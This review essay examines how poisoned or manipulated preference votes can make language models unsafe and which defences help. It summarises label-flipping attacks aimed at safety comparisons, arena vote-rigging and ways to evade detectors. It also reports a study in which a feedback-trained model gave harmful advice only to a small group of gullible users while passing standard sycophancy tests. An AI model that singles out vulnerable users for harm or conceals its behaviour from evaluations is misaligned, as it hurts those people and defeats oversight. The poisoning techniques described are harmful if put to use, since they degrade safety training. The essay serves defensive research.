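
Repeating the process with fresh comparisons did not help at first. The bias rose to nearly 100% in each of the first three rounds. It rose more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the new pairs contained two biased replies, so those pairs did not train the reward model to score the word higher. But the quality of the replies also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

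This suggests how unsafe content could spread even when honest raters wouldn't knowingly vote for it. They might prefer an answer that is clearer and more complete than its rival but contains a subtle hazard. Hahm and colleagues found the effect with propaganda, brand promotion and goals such as self-preservation when they chose the highest-scoring of several replies. It disappeared when the biased replies were no better than the others. Raters who noticed the hazard might mark the answer down, which would weaken the link with quality.

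The team built the original model to show this effect, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces it. They also trained two models without the built-in link on the biased comparisons. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, a much smaller effect. None of these experiments used false votes or displayed popularity.

New honest labels can correct other faults more easily. Without them, a model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with small language models and used a larger reward model to simulate honest raters. New labels each round brought the reward model closer to the simulated raters' preferences, although most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

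Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original model each time. When they continued from the latest model instead, it often failed to recover from early mistakes. The effects of an attack could last for similar reasons. Restarting would remove the habits a poisoned model had learned, but the false comparisons would stay in the dataset, though their share would shrink as it grew. This is an inference, because the study didn't include attackers.

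### The 2% who reward bad behaviour

A small group can also make a model unsafe without outvoting other users, if the model can distinguish the group's members from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Some gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice.

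Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to give those users bad advice while treating the other 98% appropriately. It identified them from signs in the conversation, such as a description of the user as gullible, though the result held even when the model wasn't told this directly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' conversations.

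This is the clearest evidence that training on feedback can direct harm at a small target. Its main limitation is that a language model played the users. These simulated users also couldn't see each other's votes, and they weren't attackers, although Williams and colleagues mention that malicious users could give the same kind of feedback.

The low figure is less surprising given that the vulnerable users, though only 2% of the population, cast all the votes on their own conversations. Everyone else's honest votes covered conversations that the model could tell apart from theirs. A public tally might even have helped, because the other 98% could have seen the bad advice and voted against it.

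### Attackers can aim at safety directly

A simpler reason than popularity to expect damage to unsafe outputs is that attackers choose them. Safety data may also be easy to poison, regardless of popularity, because they are repetitive, which is how Wu and colleagues explained the success of their 0.3% attack.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, provide the best test of how much the attacker's choice of pairs matters. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into interpretable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They compared these features in the chosen and rejected replies to identify the pairs that taught safety most strongly, then flipped those pairs' labels and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on a standard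 test.

| | Flipped labels | Safety | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random flips | 0.5% | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Random flips | 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Flips of the strongest safety pairs | 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Flips of the strongest safety pairs | 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping labels at random barely changed safety accuracy, even though all the training data came from safety datasets. When Shi and colleagues carefully chose which labels to flip, changing 0.5% of them, or about 510 comparisons, cut safety accuracy by nine points. Chat accuracy stayed almost the same, so the damage was mostly limited to safety, which they had targeted. The larger model showed the same pattern.

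The attack also worked on pairs that popularity should affect least. Shi and colleagues flipped the comparisons with the strongest safety signal, where honest raters are likely to agree, but visible votes have the most influence where raters are divided. To contradict the clearest safety judgements, an attacker who relies on popularity needs to sway other raters, while one who can submit false labels directly does not.

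Popularity could still play a part, because an attacker could choose an unsafe target and then benefit from herding. To separate the two explanations, researchers could place the same number of false votes on safe and unsafe targets with similar coverage, and show the tally to only half of the later voters. If popularity concentrates damage on unsafe outputs, showing the tally should increase the damage to unsafe targets more than to safe ones. If attackers' choices and repetitive data explain the damage, unsafe targets should be just as vulnerable when the tally is hidden as when it is shown.

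### The case for each side

The popularity claim is more plausible for a popular answer on a specialist forum that gives confident, well-written and slightly wrong advice about combining two medicines than for a bomb recipe. Few readers know enough to object, moderators see nothing to remove, and the safe alternative is an unwelcome suggestion to ask a doctor. Without false votes, the bad answer would already do about as well as the safe one, or better, so early false votes could bring it more readers and more approval. A model trained on those votes might then repeat the advice in the same appealing style. Each step is plausible and has some support from a separate study.

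A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that popularity concentrates the damage on unsafe outputs. The same loop would promote an overrated novel or a mediocre recipe, where opinions are at least as divided and there is no safety rule to check the answer against. Outputs that many voters recognise as harmful start behind, and displaying honest votes puts them further behind. Most preference data also come from people who never see a tally, so the loop can't operate there.

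The sceptic has the better argument on present evidence. The claim that popularity concentrates the damage on unsafe outputs is most credible for hidden or appealing harms in forum data. It would become more credible if an experiment showed that visible votes strongly sway people in side-by-side comparisons. Attackers who want to make a model unsafe can already do so more directly by mislabelling the clearest safety comparisons they can reach.

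## Which protections work, and against which part of the problem?

Hiding scores from voters should stop herding, but it does nothing about false labels, which no protection tested so far reliably stops. Wu and colleagues tried three general-purpose defences on safety data, and their attack remained almost 100% effective. A newer method does better against very large attacks, but against the smallest attack tested it does worse than no defence.

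### Changing what voters see

A site can hide scores or delay them until an output has been up for a while. Voters can't follow a score they can't see, so the judgement effect disappears. The exposure effect shrinks too, as in Music Lab, where visitors who saw no download counts spread their downloads more evenly across songs. But if the site still sorts by the hidden scores, the top outputs keep getting most of the readers.

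Showing outputs in random order addresses the part of the problem caused by sorting them by popularity. In Music Lab, success was less unequal when songs appeared in random order than when the most downloaded came first, and in Li and colleagues' simulations, coordinated accounts gained nothing under random ranking. However, random order also shows visitors more bad outputs. A site could compromise by filling only a few places on each page at random. This would bring honest votes to outputs that attackers had pushed down the ranking, much as contrarian users did in Fujisaki and Yang's simulation.

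A site can also hide an output's score until it has enough votes. Fujisaki and Yang found that the attack added almost no overall error once each item had five or ten honest ratings. But a site can't tell which votes are honest, so its threshold has to count all of them. Suppose honest raters reject an unsafe output nine times out of ten, and attackers cast two early votes for it. If the score appears after three votes, the unsafe output will usually be ahead by 2 to 1. If the score appears after 20, the output will be behind by about 16 to 4. Attackers who know the threshold can cast more votes, though, and outputs in quiet threads may never reach it.

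None of these changes corrects flipped labels, and a reward model learns from those labels whether or not anyone saw a tally. Hiding scores also keeps voters from seeing that most people rejected a dangerous answer. In the earlier illustration, the unsafe output did better with votes hidden than with votes visible.

Chatbot arenas hide the models' names and filter out replies that reveal them, but this is weak protection because replies can often be traced to the model that wrote them. Fleisig and colleagues took replies from an arena dataset and calculated the probability of each reply under each open-weight model. Picking the model with the highest probability identified the source with more than 80% precision. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised 25 models about 79% of the time on new prompts. On batches of 30 replies from the real site, it identified between 22 and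 30 correctly.

### Checking who votes

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many votes. Min and colleagues suggest that a daily limit per internet address could stop an attacker who votes falsely only when the target model appears. But an attacker who rigs every contest needs only a few hundred votes, and 30 accounts limited to ten votes a day could cast 300 in a single day. Adding honest votes didn't help much either. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary votes to the simulation, the attacks moved the target model about one place less on average.

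A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues tested a rule that suspends anyone who casts 100 identical votes in a row and discards their next 200 votes. The rule removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. The attacker can evade it by voting at random in those contests instead.

The second test compared each account's votes with those of normal users. It caught the random voters and also the strongest attack, which rigs every contest using the full voting history. But when about 20% of that attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. A version that uses only the public leaderboard scores was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

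Detectors of fake profiles in recommender systems face the same difficulty, since profiles written by language models can evade some detectors. A preference rater who lies on 2% of pairs leaves even less evidence than a fake profile does.

Instead of banning suspicious raters, a developer can give them less weight. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied a method that estimates each rater's reliability without knowing any correct answers. Every rater judges the same pairs, and the method records how strongly each rater's answers agree with everyone else's. It then extracts the main pattern of agreement (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix), which gives each rater i a weight v_i. The combined verdict on a pair is

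sign(Σ v_i f_i),

where f_i is +1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. Raters who often agree with the rest of the crowd get large weights, and erratic ones get small weights.

Chhan and colleagues tested this method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong 15–40% of the time. Its error rate was lower than that of a simple majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The method assumes that most raters share the same goal and that their errors are independent. Attackers who agree with one another break the second assumption. If they are also most of the raters on a narrow subject, the honest raters will appear unreliable.

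Even a few attackers are a problem if they behave honestly on most items. In another simulation, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights clearly separated the two groups. Once the robot learned to do both, the groups gave the same answers and the weights no longer separated them. In the same way, an attacker who agrees with everyone on 98% of pairs gets nearly full weight and can use it on the other 2%. Chhan and colleagues cite a proof that the method withstands small groups trying to steer the result, but they did not test any attackers.

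Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the comparisons over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each, though they didn't test either idea. Suppose four of 70 annotators are dishonest and the developer assigns work at random. With one annotator per comparison, they corrupt 5.7% of the comparisons on which all honest people agree. With three annotators and a majority vote, they corrupt only 0.7%, because at least two of them have to be assigned the same comparison to change its result.

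Majority voting protects less where honest annotators disagree. When honest annotators dissent 10% of the time, a single attacker can win a three-person vote if one of the others dissents. At that rate, the attack adds 3.2 percentage points to the share of wrong labels with three annotators per comparison, compared with 5.1 points with one. Majority voting therefore mainly protects clear safety judgements, and it triples the labelling cost.

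### Correcting or removing votes

If a site keeps its full voting history, it can try to estimate how people would have voted without seeing the scores. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* models the chance of an upvote on Stack Exchange as

σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)).

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length and D is its rank on the page. The other letters measure how much each of these matters to voters. After fitting the formula, the method averages over different ranks and tallies to estimate how people would vote if neither depended on the answer. In effect, a vote counts more if the answer was low on the page or the voter went against the majority.

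The researchers had no record of the answers' true quality, so they used the tone of users' comments and GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings as substitutes. In about three-quarters of 120 communities, the adjusted ranking matched the substitute better than both the raw votes and an older correction. The match was still weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.26, where 1 means the same order.

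The study didn't test false votes, and the adjustment could make some attacks stronger. The formula gives extra weight to any vote against the majority, whether it comes from an honest minority or from attackers downvoting a popular safety warning. The method also needs the order in which votes arrived. SHP stores only final scores, so the method can't correct for the early votes that SHP's later-comment rule misses.

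Filtering has the opposite bias because it removes votes that look unlikely. Min and colleagues discarded votes for a model when its opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning under the existing scores. This reduced the gain from their strongest attack from about ten places to six. With a 90% threshold, the filter made almost no difference.

The stricter filter would also discard many honest votes. If one model beats another in 75% of contests, a 70% threshold removes every honest vote for the weaker model, so the stronger one appears to win every time.

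Shi and colleagues filtered comparisons by content. Their SAFER method scores each pair by how much safer the chosen reply looks than the rejected one. They flipped the highest-scoring pairs to attack a reward model and removed the lowest-scoring pairs to improve one.

| Comparisons removed | Safety accuracy, smaller model | Safety accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
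| 4% with the lowest scores | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| 10% with the lowest scores | 93.4 | 95.8 |

The data contained ordinary labelling errors but no planted flips. The filter should still catch the kind of attack Shi and colleagues carried out, because flipping a pair reverses the sign of its score and moves the clearest safety judgements from the top of the list to the bottom. This assumes the attack hasn't distorted the features the scores are based on. An attacker could also avoid the filter by flipping pairs with scores near zero.

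Shi and colleagues say that heavier filtering removes rare borderline cases that the reward model needs. One of their examples is a question about how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen reply gave writing advice and the rejected one refused to help, but the pair got a negative score. Removing pairs like this could teach a reward model to prefer needless refusals. Another pair with a negative score was mislabelled, since the chosen reply helped someone misuse another person's private information, and removing that pair makes a reward model safer.

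### Defences during training

Wu and colleagues tested three defences on their safety data. One flags comparisons whose numerical summaries stand out. Another trains a reward model, removes the comparisons the model fits worst, and retrains it. The third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it, which limits the influence of any single label. None had a significant effect when 0.3% of the labels were flipped. A fourth defence, Meta-Sift, was impractical for a model as large as theirs.

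Honest disagreement may explain why removing badly fitted comparisons didn't help. The researchers gave this defence the number of false labels and had it remove one and a half times as many comparisons, or about 135 for an attack with 90 flips. If honest annotators dissent on 10% of 30,000 comparisons, the model will also fit about 3,000 honest comparisons badly. If it fits the flips no worse than these, the defence will remove only about four of the 90.

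ALIBI worked better on other data. With 10% of the labels flipped in the Amazon reviews, it reduced the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped with two of the three simulated robots. A simpler, linear reward model was also harder to attack than a neural network. On the Amazon data, attackers had to flip 10% of the labels to succeed every time against the linear model, and 5% against the neural network.

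In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published what they believe is the first version of DPO designed to resist deliberate label flips. In the simplified form of DPO they study, a flip shifts the training signal by

s = β‖ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)‖,

where ψ is a numerical summary of a reply and β is a DPO setting. Swapping the two replies doesn't change s, so a developer can calculate it even if the labels are false. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest s. It makes no attempt to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight, and either version can add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

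The guarantee requires that K is at least the true number of flips, that the model scores replies using a fixed list of features, and that training stays within a bounded region. Under those conditions, whichever labels the attacker flips, the training signal differs from that of clean data by at most

b + Kδ / (N − K).

N is the number of comparisons, δ is the largest s that remains after trimming, and b is the error from discarding good data. Another theorem turns this into a limit on how far the trained model can drift.

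The guarantee is loose because Yang and colleagues' general upper limit on b is at least as large as the most that K flips could shift ordinary DPO. It therefore caps the damage but doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing.

Their main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from SHP and flipped 30% of them. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and one trained on clean data with ordinary DPO, so lower is better.

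| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the largest s | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Older correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, an older method for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

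Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped the same pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because only 42% of the false labels were among the pairs it removed. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty, and WDPO did slightly better still. The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, so a developer who treats a targeted attack as random noise can make the damage much worse.

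These attacks were far larger than a small group of raters could manage. Yang and colleagues also tried smaller ones on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each. Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped. At 5%, the smallest rate tested, it left the model 2.0 to 2.6 times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did, so the defence changed the model more than the attack had.

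Distance from a clean model also doesn't measure safety. It averages over many prompts, so it could miss a narrow attack like Wu and colleagues'.

Retraining needs separate protection. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by collecting new labels each round and restarting training from the original model, but this leaves any false comparisons in the dataset. A developer who records which rater supplied each comparison can later delete an attacker's labels and retrain, though Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets usually omit this information.

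### Which protection covers which effect

In this table, "tested" marks results from experiments or simulations. The other entries are inferences, and a dash means no direct effect is expected.

| Protection | Flipped labels | Exposure effect | Judgement effect | Retraining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or delaying scores | No protection | Tested with honest votes: weaker, but sorting by score keeps it going | Should stop it while scores are hidden | – |
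| Random order | No protection | Tested: weaker with honest votes, none in a simulated attack | – | – |
| Minimum number of votes | No protection | Tested only indirectly: earlier honest ratings blunt a simulated attack | Should weaken it | – |
| Detecting suspicious accounts | Tested on simulated arena attacks: partial, and easy to evade | Should help if the site removes their votes | Should help if the site removes their votes | – |
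| Majority vote or weighting by agreement | Tested only on simulated honest raters; should help most on clear-cut pairs | – | – | – |
| Counterfactual voting adjustment | May give false votes extra weight | Tested with honest votes: partial | Tested with honest votes: partial | – |
| Filtering unlikely votes | Tested on simulated arena attacks: partial | – | – | – |
| Filtering with SAFER | Tested only on ordinary labelling errors: helps | – | – | – |
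| General training defences | Tested: no real effect on safety data, partial elsewhere | – | – | – |
| Trim-K with a penalty | Tested: helps at 20–30% false labels, harms at 5% | – | – | – |
| New labels and a fresh start each round | Dilutes false labels but keeps them | – | – | Tested without attackers: helps |
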